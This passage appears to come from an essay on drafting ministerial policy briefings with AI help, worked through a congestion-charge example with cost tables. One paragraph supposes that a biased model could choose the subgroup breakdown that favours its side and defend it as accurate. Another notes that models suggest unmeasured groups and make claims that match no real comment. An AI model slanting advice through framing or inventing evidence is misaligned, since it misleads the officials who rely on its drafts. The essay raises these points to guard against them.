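> The congestion charge is worth adopting if the city can compensate shift workers. If it can't, the charge is worth adopting only if you give a shift worker's pound less than about twice the weight of a commuter's. Each year, the 60,000 commuters (income £60,000) would gain £150 each, with a range of £50 to £200. The 30,000 shift workers (income £20,000) would lose £180 each, and the 10,000 bus riders (income £20,000) would gain £100 each. On the best estimate, the city would gain £4.6 million a year, but the result could range from a £1.4 million loss to a £7.6 million gain because nobody has measured how much time commuters would save. One engineer warns that drivers avoiding the centre could jam the ring road, which would mean a loss of £10.4 million. The city hasn't modelled this. Paying each shift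 worker £180 a year in full compensation would cost each commuter £90, leaving commuters £60 better off on the best estimate but £40 worse off at the bottom of the range. The city surveyed commuters but not shift workers. Home carers who drive between clients might also lose, but no source mentions them, so the city should ask care agencies. A six-month pilot in part of the city would measure commuters' gains and ring road traffic, but not how much weight the shift workers' losses deserve. Running the pilot first makes sense if avoiding a loss matters more to you than getting the gain sooner.

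### Length and hedging

The second briefing is about four times as long as the first but still takes only about a minute to read. To keep it short, the drafter should include an unknown only if it could change the decision. The ring road meets this condition, but the exact gain for bus riders doesn't, because the net benefit would be £3.6 million even if they gained nothing. The drafter can note in an annex that the point at which a minister should reject the charge would then move from about twice to about 1.7 times.

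Nobody seems to have tested this rule on ministers. Toma and Bell's experiment gives some support for including per-person figures, and Vivalt and Coville's gives some for putting a range beside the figure it applies to.

Defensive hedging needs a different rule. The drafter should say how large each doubt is, what causes it and, where possible, what would settle it. The first briefing's "all forecasts are uncertain" does none of this, so the drafter should delete it.

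Van der Bles and colleagues tested part of this rule on the public, and the results favoured numerical ranges over vague words. But an adviser can also hedge by giving a very wide range. A department could discourage this by recording the ranges in its briefings and checking their calibration later, though this is only a proposal.

### When the evidence is strong

Suppose a good trial shows that each commuter would gain between £140 and £160. The net benefit would then be between £4.0 million and £5.2 million. The model should simply advise a minister who counts all pounds equally to adopt the charge, and remove the wide range and the offer of a pilot to measure commuters' gains. Keeping them just because the template has a heading for unknowns would make the evidence look weaker than it is.

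The drafting rule is to give a doubt space in proportion to the evidence for it, and to remove the heading if nothing belongs under it. The engineer's warning gets two sentences because it could reverse the decision, and the minister learns that it comes from one person and that nobody has modelled it. If a traffic study ruled out the jam, the briefing should omit the warning. This rule is also a proposal; the executive order and Anthropic's constitution contain similar guidance, but neither is evidence that models can follow it in a briefing.

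If a minister gives extra weight to shift workers' losses, the briefing should keep the condition about how much a pound matters to those workers.

### Groups that nobody has measured

The home carers in the second briefing were not drawn from any survey or comment. They are a reasonable guess, but a model can produce 20 such guesses in seconds, and some will be wrong. A drafter should keep groups the model has only suggested out of the table of measured effects. For each of these groups, the briefing should state why its members might lose and who could confirm it. The model should not make up figures or quotations for them. The minister needs only the one or two most plausible suggestions, and an official can check the rest.

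The DOCKETBench results with personas give some support for using a model to suggest groups, but not for trusting its suggestions, since most of the models' claims matched no real comment.

Nobody has tested whether the words "no source mentions them" stop a reader from treating the carers as an established group. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because labelling political messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive in the experiment Hedrih reported.

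### Politics in the choice of groups

A model can influence the decision by how it divides people into groups, even if it states no opinion and gets every figure right. These three breakdowns use the same data.

| Breakdown | Average yearly effect on each person |
|---|---|
| By transport | Drivers +£40, bus riders +£100 |
| By income | People on £60,000 +£150, people on £20,000 −£110 |
| By transport and working hours | Commuters +£150, shift workers −£180, bus riders +£100 |

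The first table shows no losers, because the commuters' gains hide the shift workers' losses. The second table makes the charge look like a transfer from poor to rich, and hides the bus riders' gain. A model biased for or against the charge could choose the table that supports its side and defend it as accurate.

A useful rule is to split any group in which some people gain and others lose, until a further split would not change the advice or the data run out. For the charge, the rule leads to the third breakdown, whatever the drafter thinks of motorists. The rule follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has tested whether models apply it consistently. If no survey recorded working hours, the model could produce only one of the first two breakdowns, and the briefing should warn that each average may hide losers.

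The rule can't help with groups that are missing from the data altogether. To find them, an official could start with a list from outside the model, such as the groups in official guidance. She could then ask the model who would lose if the city adopts the charge and, in a separate request, who would lose if it doesn't. The first answer might include shops in the centre, and the second might include children with asthma who live beside busy roads. She should keep the minister's view out of both requests.

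The evidence for this is indirect. The DeFrame results support asking the question in opposite wordings, and Fu and colleagues' results support keeping opinions out of the request, but neither study measured whether these practices make a model's list of losers more complete. Ascher also proposes that reviewers see the prompts behind a draft. A reviewer who reads only the finished page can't know that the request began, "The minister has already promised this charge."
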